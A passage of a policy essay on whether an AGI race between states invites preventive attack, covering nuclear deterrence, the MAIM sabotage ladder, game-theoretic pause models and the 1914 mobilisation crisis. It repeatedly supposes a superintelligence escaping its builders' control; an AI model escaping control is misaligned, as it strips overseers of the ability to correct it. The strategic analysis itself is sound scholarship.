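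The promise doesn't have to be perfect if A already doubts the danger. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose A thinks each of these claims has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is 12.5%. In the example of the closing window, striking now is better than never striking only if A puts the danger above 34%. If A put each chance at 80%, the danger would be 51%, and B would have to do much more to reassure A.

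### Could advanced AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A would have much less to fear from B's breakthrough if its nuclear weapons still deterred B afterwards. Fearon's essay argues that they would, even if AI far exceeded human ability. To escape A's deterrent, B would have to destroy A's nuclear forces before A could use them, or stop nearly everything A launched.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 200 targets and B has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9% per target, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Fearon adds that B could not know these probabilities, because it cannot rehearse an attack that depends on thousands of uncertain steps. A could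 also make the task harder with decoys. Fearon cites a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer.

A perfect defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors, and a state that no longer trusts its missiles can find other ways to deliver a weapon. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have helped prompt work on Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

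Fearon uses North Korea to show what even a small deterrent can do. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. If he is right, a state that grew enormously rich through AI still couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after its army has lost, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

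Delaney also thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can keep command systems off outside networks, and a mostly successful attempt to disable an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. He adds that a state with a decisive advantage might leave its rival alone, even if it were sure to win, if a confrontation would put some of its own cities at risk or make it lose valuable trade.

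Some analysts also think a breakthrough could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of American AI leadership, and Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them.

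Fearon anticipates this kind of argument in his essay. He writes that if one may assume any power that the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on AI at once, everywhere. Few governments would accept that conclusion. The comparison with gorillas also doesn't help a government considering a disarming strike, which needs near certainty that the strike will work. But a government that fears being disarmed needs much less certainty to act. If A's leaders see even a small chance that B's AI has found their submarines, they may put their forces on higher alert or prepare to launch sooner.

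Fearon agrees that a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear rival is unlikely, but he sees more danger in "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis", which could get worse if states are tempted to strike first. A state may also respond to a rival's AI improvements by building more weapons or changing how it controls them, and both responses carry risks.

### Racing into the "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan models two states racing to deploy AGI. He uses "preemption" to mean deciding to deploy first. Neither state attacks the other, so the model has no second strike.

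The AI works as intended with probability π and is then worth V, of which the state that came second gets a share S. If the AI goes wrong, both states lose D. The state that deploys first also pays a fixed cost I. The payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). Deployment is worth more than 0 only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because both states race to deploy there even though each expects to lose by doing so.

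If π is 0.5, D is 100, I is 5 and S is 0, the thresholds for V are 10 and 110. When V is 60, the first state to deploy gets −25 and the other gets −50. Both would prefer that nobody deploy, but if one of them is going to, each would rather do it than let the other. If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 1,010 while the lower one stays at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region between the thresholds without making either state more reluctant to race.

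When D is 100, the upper threshold equals Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike. But a state that waits in a nuclear standoff keeps the peace, while one that waits in the AI race gets a payoff of −50, because its rival deploys anyway.

This difference depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and the rival won't stop. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

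Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every field, so he sets S near 0 and rules out a second strike. If Fearon and Delaney are right, a nuclear-armed loser keeps its territory and government, so S should be higher. If S is 0.4, the lower threshold rises from 10 to 50 and the upper one from 110 to 183. The region disappears only when S reaches about 0.48, meaning the loser gets almost half of what the AI is worth. Nuclear weapons may not raise S that far, because they protect a country's territory better than its share of new wealth.

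A second strike could also punish the winner directly. If deploying first brought an expected loss of 50 from retaliation, the lower threshold would rise from 10 to 110. But a threat to use nuclear weapons because a rival has switched on an AI system is hard to believe. A threat to use them if the rival then tries to impose its will with the system is more credible.

In Tan's model, states can only wait or deploy, and adding the option of a strike changes what they do. If V is 20, deploying first is worth −45 and waiting is worth −50. Suppose a strike on the rival's programme costs 20 and has a 60% chance of ensuring that nobody deploys. The strike is then worth −20 − 0.4 × 50 = −40, which is better than deploying or waiting. A state too far behind to deploy would prefer striking to waiting whenever a strike cost less than 30. It could have this motive even if it did not fear domination,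 because an accident with its rival's AI would harm it too.

A government's confidence in its own safety measures makes the race worse. It might think its own AI has a 60% chance of working as intended and its rival's only 50%. With D at 100, it would then prefer to be first even if V were 0, because it believes the catastrophe it prevents is more likely than the one it risks. Both governments can believe at the same time that their own AI is the safer one.

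### How likely is a preventive attack?

If nuclear deterrence survives, it discourages a preventive attack by making the attack more dangerous and leaving the attacker with less to fear from the rival's breakthrough. But leaders act on their beliefs about AI, and they may not share Fearon's confidence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also wrote for the Perry World House and RAND volume, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

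In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. They ask whether a state might fight to deny its rivals the advantages of AGI or to keep those advantages for itself. The newsletter Import AI summarised their answer as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". Experts who brief officials therefore face a dilemma, because the more seriously a government takes the technology, the more it may fear a rival that has it.

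Zachary Burdette also wrote "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" with Karl Mueller of RAND and two others. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of published estimates of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

Mueller's essay in the same volume as Fearon's gives reasons why China might not attack an American AI programme even if China were behind. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would damage research they hoped to learn from. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

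Delaney puts the chance of an attack higher. If the United States were on its way to building superintelligence alone, he thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power as a result. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American development by at least six months. Together these give a 42% chance of such an attack. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and he lists strong reasons against them, including China's fear of escalation, its hope of catching up and the lack of any clear line at which to act. He also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as attacks, and considers them much more likely than missile strikes.

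Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

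Attacks on AI programmes could also begin during a war over something else. Rendall and colleagues, Mueller and Delaney all mention Taiwan, whose factories supply a large share of the world's advanced chips. If A and B were already at war, a strike on B's data centres would add less to the retaliation A expected. If this reduced A's expected loss from striking from 12 to 4 in the example of the closing window, A would prefer striking to doing nothing if it put the danger above 11%, rather than 34%.

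## Can paired threats hold both states back?

A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI programme may never have to do so, because the rival can avoid the attack by holding back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built the MAIM proposal on that hope. Their critics doubt that a rival would know where to stop, or would believe the threat. Other writers put more trust in each state's promise to hold back for as long as the other does.

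### The case for MAIM

A rival's superintelligence could harm other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. A government in control could use it to dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses to a superintelligence project, with roughly five rungs:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of its AI.
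3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power stations.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens other targets or widens the conflict.

They think a state would probably not need to go as far as missiles.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) call it the default because the threat exists without a treaty. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), this is partly because frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands need no special excuse to prepare such attacks, because spying on rivals' technology and planning to disrupt it are their normal work.

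Several unreliable methods of sabotage can together be enough to deter B. Suppose A has four independent ways to stop B's project: a bribed engineer, a flaw in the software, a cut in chip supplies and an attack on the power station. If each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Even if A noticed a crossing only half the time, B would face a 38% chance of losing its project, well above the 25% that was enough to deter it when it stood to gain 10 and lose 30.

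Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that states will have to work to maintain this deterrence. They want states to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. States should also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. Inspections could later supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This is the opposite of a ride-out posture, because MAIM depends on each side's programme staying vulnerable.

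MAIM leaves more to human judgement than A's standing order does. Hendrycks and colleagues do not call for attacks, and a state's leaders need not order one in response to any particular sign. Two governments would still come close to paired commitments if they agreed exactly how each act would be answered.

Commentators disagree about how far the threat already exists. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* expects MAIM to become the default as nations recognize it, and urges the United States to make its own threat clear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that few governments understand the idea yet, and that the case for it confuses what states will do with what they should do. A defender who replied under their article separated the two, writing that states can already cripple each other's projects and that they should preserve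 this vulnerability as the technology changes.

### Where the line is

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. Today's research, in which AI assists people, would be permitted.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make the line useless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If they are right, there is less need for an automatic response. In the earlier example, A needed ten weeks to act, including four to confirm the sign. A standing order would therefore make a difference only if the recursion took between about four and ten weeks. A six-month recursion would leave plenty of time to act without one, and a three-week recursion would be over before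 A had confirmed the sign.

Their fallback is to draw the line earlier, with a wider safety margin. This would give A more time, but it would also cover more work that has nothing to do with a bid for dominance, so B would need a better reason to accept it.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Laws, too, rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable".

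A vague line works better when the threatened response is harsh than when it is mild. Suppose B thinks A's line is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 100% of research done by AI. Each extra percentage point of automation is worth 0.5 to B and adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of an attack. If B would lose 30 in an attack, each extra point carries an expected loss of 0.75, so B stops at 60%. If B would lose only 12, the expected loss is 0.3, and B automates everything. A known line at 80% would stop B in both cases. The generals' threat was nuclear, but most of the MAIM ladder is sabotage, so a vague version of the ladder may not restrain B at all.

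A standing order has to be clear to the people who carry it out. A's government could keep its red line secret from B, but its analysts would still need a definite sign to look for.

### What A can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies may watch the wrong things. MAIM relies mainly on tracking computing power, chips and data centres, but better algorithms can bring sudden progress without much new hardware. Counting China's chips would not have warned senior officials in Washington about DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised them when it was released in January 2025. The Chinese company had spent considerably less on it than American companies spend on leading models.

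The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

Such mistakes could make up most of the warnings. Suppose B has a 2% chance of being in a recursion in any given month. A's indicator gives a warning in 90% of the months when B is, and in 5% of the months when it isn't. The chance that a warning is correct is then

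(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27.

About three warnings in four are false, although the indicator is rarely wrong in any single month. If a second indicator of the same quality made its mistakes independently, 87% of the warnings given by both would be true. But chips, data centres and electricity use would all rise together if B built a cloud service, so A could have three indicators and only one independent piece of evidence. Arnold wants analysts to track algorithms, methods of learning from less data, talent and energy as well, which would help because those can change separately.

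Better spying can also alarm B, because the access that lets A monitor B's research also lets A steal it, and B cannot tell which A intends. B may respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its programme look backward. Arnold thinks this would be rational for China, even though the United States would become more suspicious if it found out.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this. They reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for dialogue and inspection would improve that information. The reply holds if states would attack on weak evidence even without a declared threat. If they would otherwise hesitate, declaring one increases the danger, because a government that has promised to act on a warning has more to lose by waiting to check it.

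Arnold also fears a spiral like the one Schelling described, in which each government attacks first because it expects the other to. But B could still retaliate after a strike on its laboratory, so A would gain from striking first only if it could also disable B's cyber units. Poor observation therefore pushes states more directly towards sabotage by mistake than towards preemption.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

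Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed the MAIM paper for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that B would be about as badly off halting its AI programme as having it attacked, since it loses the programme either way. B might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

The objection depends on how much the threat covers. Suppose an ordinary AI programme is worth 6 to B, a recursion would add 10, and an attack would destroy everything. If A forbids the whole programme, obeying leaves B with nothing, so B does better to continue unless an attack is certain. If A forbids only the recursion, obeying leaves B with 6. Attempting the recursion is worth 16(1 − q), where q is the chance that A stops it, so B holds back when q is above 62.5%. The narrow line that Hendrycks and Khoja favour therefore answers much of the objection, but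 only if A can hit a forbidden project and otherwise leave B's laboratories alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that cannot be deterred. Such a rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and might choose less provocative methods. Its opponents would gain time and a clearer idea of its intentions.

A threat also fails if A would not dare to carry it out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not consider the basic MAIM threat credible and prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then find it safer to risk American dominance than to attack.

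Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the fear of a breakthrough. In the opening example, A counted B's breakthrough as a loss of 50 and sabotage as a loss of 30. If A counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, each percentage point of risk adds 10 to the expected loss from sabotage. A would carry out its threat only if it estimated the risk at less than 2%.

B can try to push the risk above that. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attack on its AI projects. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed lines. Suppose B makes such a commitment and the risk of nuclear war rises to 5%. A's loss from sabotage is now 80. Its loss from accepting the breakthrough is 50, or 70 if it has issued a public order and would lose face by ignoring it, so A backs down. But if A stakes another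 20 on the order, it loses 90 by accepting the breakthrough, so it attacks. Each government can strengthen its commitment to overcome the other's, and if deterrence then fails, nuclear war is more likely than before. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney also thought the option plausible but destabilising.

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively. They expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which people in 1930 would have found absurd. Norms may change, but a threat has to be credible under the norms that exist when it is made. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments still regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on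 data centres as unacceptable. The Global Times likened talk of such strikes to terrorism, so Chinese officials may well see an attack on their laboratories as aggression and respond accordingly.

### What sabotage can achieve

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line, visible attacks and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find MAIM weak or doubtful on all seven. A victim can rebuild its data centres, train its models elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or move underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these defences take time and make a laboratory less competitive. They also think the comparison is unfair because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards.

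The reply is strongest for a single attack, but the aim is to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can set up reliable inspections. If each successful attack delays B by six months, a three-year delay takes six successes in a row. With a 70% chance of success each time, the chance that all six succeed is 12%, and at 90% it is still only 53%. B's engineers would also learn from each attack. A is unlikely to hold B back for long by force, so the arrangement works only if B gives up or agrees to inspections early on.

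Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a project that is likely to fail is unattractive no matter who damages it. They also want early, limited attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. These aims conflict, because a warning works only if the target recognizes the attack and knows who carried it out. If B's engineers mistake a spoiled training run for a fault in their own software, B receives no warning, and if they blame a third state, B thinks the warning came from the wrong government.

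A more serious problem arises when B has done nothing wrong. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, a state that protects its project and rejects inspection despite repeated pressure has amply confirmed its belligerent intentions. But a peaceful state would also protect its data centres after a foreign attack. Suppose a hostile B would do so 90% of the time and a peaceful B 60% of the time. If A initially put the chance that B was in a recursion at 27%, seeing B's new defences should raise it only to about 36%. An official who took the defences as proof would escalate against an innocent rival and give it more to defend against, so a single mistake would start a spiral.

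The ladder also gives A time for second thoughts and, at each rung, another chance to discover that the first report was wrong. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state may be more willing to attack if it can use methods short of nuclear weapons, because it expects the war to stay limited. If A would bomb in 10% of disputes, with a 20% chance of war each time, the chance of war is 2% per dispute. If A instead uses sabotage in half of all disputes, with a 5% chance of war each time, the chance of war per dispute rises to 2.5%.

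In their paper with Rendall, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that a government might even risk nuclear war over a rival's decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute this. They consider escalation unavoidable if states are rational and have no cooperative measures, and they offer the ladder as a way to make it more orderly. Their case for MAIM is therefore strongest when the alternative is an unrestrained race in which states attack without warning, and weaker if states could cooperate without first threatening each other.

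### Promises to hold back

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know it. On those assumptions, a race would invite attack by rivals. It would also leave the winner with a system stronger than any army, which it might fail to control. Even if the winner did control the system, a few people at home would have enormous power over everyone else. A well-informed state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

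If so, the two states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. Both prefer mutual restraint, and they race only if they do not trust each other enough.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts their explanation.) If p is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Restraint is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

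That conclusion depends on the other payoffs as well as on the gap between 10 and 1.

| | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's figures | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| Racing alone is almost as good as mutual restraint | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Being left behind is a disaster | 2 | −50 | 86% |
| Racing alone is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 0 | no amount is enough |

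The third row may be closest to their own assumptions, since they treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a state. The trust needed would then be eight times as high as in their example. Another of their examples shows why restraint can fail. The United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

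Each state could try to build trust with a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if the other does. If the promise is believable, it would be enough to make the other side hold back, because that side would gain nothing by racing. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any ordinary penalty could hold a state to its promise when its survival is at stake, so they rely mainly on inspections, which don't change the payoffs but let each side see what the other is doing.

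Inspectors who see enough to check compliance may also see military secrets, and states often reject arms control for that reason. Arms control works best when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and isn't essential to a country's economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres, although they admit that training spread over many sites could change this. The first condition would also fail if CNAS is right that advanced AI may arrive without a clear, observable break from ordinary systems.

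Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses. They argue that armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that some states would break their word without a threat of force. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that a race is so dangerous to everyone that the prospect of one may be enough to make states keep their word.

### When a pause is in both states' interest

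In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad a loss of control would have to be for self-interested states to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If no superintelligence escapes control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, in which case both states lose C.

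Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. With equal rivals and the authors' low setting for uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against one that pauses wins 82% of the time. If the winner takes everything, racing alone is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

while pausing together is worth 0.5, because each is equally likely to win safely. A pause can hold when C is above about 1.59. Above about 8.86, each state pauses even if the other races.

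| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | What happens | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | both race | no amount is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | either outcome is stable | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | either outcome is stable | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | both pause | none |

The figures follow from the paper's formulas. At a C of 2, where losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, each state still has to be 79% sure of the other's promise. Promises are both needed and useful over a wide range of C, but near the lower end of that range they have to be very reliable.

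Both states also have to share the fear, because one unworried government is enough to start the race. If A estimates C at 5 and B estimates it at 1, B races whatever A does. A then does better by racing too, even though it expects to lose from the race.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit falls from 1.59 to 0.81. Roussel and colleagues credit *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) with an important challenge to the belief that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive also suggests a smaller advantage. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

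An unequal race can produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. By racing against a paused leader, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which makes racing worth 0.21 to it and pausing 0.12. A threat to resume unless the laggard also pauses would deter the laggard if it were believed, since a race between the two would be worth −0.20 to it. But the leader gets 0.51 if it stays paused and 0.45 if it resumes, so the laggard has no reason to believe the threat.

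The model has a single round and leaves out sabotage. "Pause" in the model means development with maximum safety, so one side still wins eventually. A ban that kept anyone from having superintelligence would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, summits and opinion polls as evidence that perceptions of C are rising. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The polls are American, and none of this evidence shows how the Chinese leadership rates the danger.

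*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), begins with a more pessimistic model. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but they face a prisoner's dilemma and both adopt a policy of sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. In many games, repetition helps cooperation because players can punish cheating later, but it cannot do so if a breakthrough would end the contest.

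MAIM's defenders hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's first model both states practise it. His models allow cooperation on non-proliferation only once he adds risks that build up and affect both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. A simple example with invented payoffs shows how this could work. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each state, sabotaging a cooperative rival 4, cooperating while the rival sabotages 0, and mutual sabotage 1. Each state does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Now each state's sabotage also adds to a shared danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage is then worth 2.5 and cooperation still 3. Against a rival that sabotages, sabotage is worth −2 and cooperation −1.5. Both states therefore cooperate even without trusting each other, as long as both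 believe in the shared danger.

### When the signal is wrong

If A receives a false report that B has crossed the line, a conditional threat leads A to attack a state that has not crossed it, while a conditional promise leads A only to restart its own research. B may see this and restart too, which would bring back the race, but neither state would have lost a data centre or a power station. If A's analysts find their mistake, both governments can halt their research again.

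With a 2% monthly chance of a false report on each side, a pair of threats would have a 62% chance of causing a mistaken attack within two years. A pair of promises would break down every 25 months on average. If the two governments needed three months to clear up each breakdown, they would hold back about 89% of the time.

Promises also remove B's motive to protect itself by disabling A's cyber units and airfields, because a false report would at worst lead A to resume its AI research. B would still fear a breakthrough by A, and that fear would grow each time research restarted.

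Undetected cheating is a bigger problem for promises. If A fails to notice that B has crossed the line, A keeps its own research on hold while B pulls ahead. Even if A notices, restarting its research doesn't slow B down. If B needs only six weeks to get from the first sign to a breakthrough, A will probably be too late to catch up, and an attack may be the only way to stop B. If B needs a year, A can spend three months checking the sign and still have nine months to resume its research, demand an inspection or threaten sabotage.

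## What happened when past rivals tied their responses to each other's moves?

States have tied military responses to each other's moves before, though nobody has tried paired commitments against AI breakthroughs. In July 1914, European armies had plans that depended on how soon their neighbours prepared for war, and within two weeks most of the great powers were fighting. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared much faster nuclear responses but never carried them out.

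### Nine days in 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and had Germany's support. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Each army relied on reservists. Mobilising, which meant calling them up and sending them to the frontier by train, could multiply an army's strength within two weeks. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera traced how each move led to the next.

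| Date | Move | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum | To act before other powers could intervene |
| 25–26 July | Russia and France secretly begin preliminary measures | Fear for Serbia and fear of secret German preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | To forestall mediation |
| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary only | To deter an invasion of Serbia and match Austrian preparations |
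| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders general mobilisation | Belief that war with Germany was coming and that delay would be disastrous |
| 31 July, 1 p.m. | Germany begins preliminary mobilisation | Confirmation of the Russian order, 75 minutes earlier |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises fully and invades Luxembourg | A war plan that required an immediate attack |

The German plan was the closest to a standing order. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia had more men but took longer to assemble them. So the plan sent most of the German army through Belgium to defeat France before Russia was ready. It depended on capturing the Belgian railway junction of Liège, with its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could defend it. The army had no plan to mobilise and then wait, so an order to mobilise was also an order to attack. The planners kept the Liège operation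 so secret that even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it.

Van Evera blames a "cult of the offensive" for the rush to mobilise in 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, but European officers believed that attackers would win quickly, so even small delays seemed fatal. General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first, which by Joffre's reckoning was worth 20 to 48 miles.

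Officials also misjudged what they could hide and what they could detect. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently thought Russia could mobilise without Germany finding out at once. He was astonished when the German ambassador brought to his ministry one of the red posters calling up the reservists. Russian commanders remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilised near their border in 1912 without their noticing, and they did not want to be caught unprepared again. In Paris, Joffre concluded on 28 July that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least seven days. Germany announced its first preliminary measures the next day.

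Van Evera claims only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". He had to infer motives from scattered remarks, some of which are evidence against preemption. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia because the German army would still be ready first. German leaders also had a preventive motive, since they expected Russia's army to be too strong for them by about 1917. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

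### Did the timetables force the war?

In her popular history *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman described leaders who tried to step back from war while military schedules dragged them forward. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He argues that Russia's leaders understood the risk of their preliminary military measures, because otherwise they would have had no reason to hide them. They also knew that Germany's plan depended on speed, so Germany could not wait while Russia prepared. On 30 July, French officials urged the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

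Trachtenberg also disputes that military preparations overwhelmed diplomacy that would otherwise have succeeded. No government had thought much about what a settlement might look like. Each was using the risk of war to make the others concede, so each had a reason to delay its own concessions. Bethmann changed course only after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and about fifteen hours later Russia ordered general mobilisation.

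Van Evera partly agrees about the timetables. Russian generals told Sazonov that they had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone and that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation. But they may have exaggerated the difficulty because they thought a partial mobilisation dangerous. Van Evera also finds that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. If so, a more flexible Russian plan would not have prevented the war. But this finding is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's telegram unless the chancellor and the generals were working towards opposite ends.

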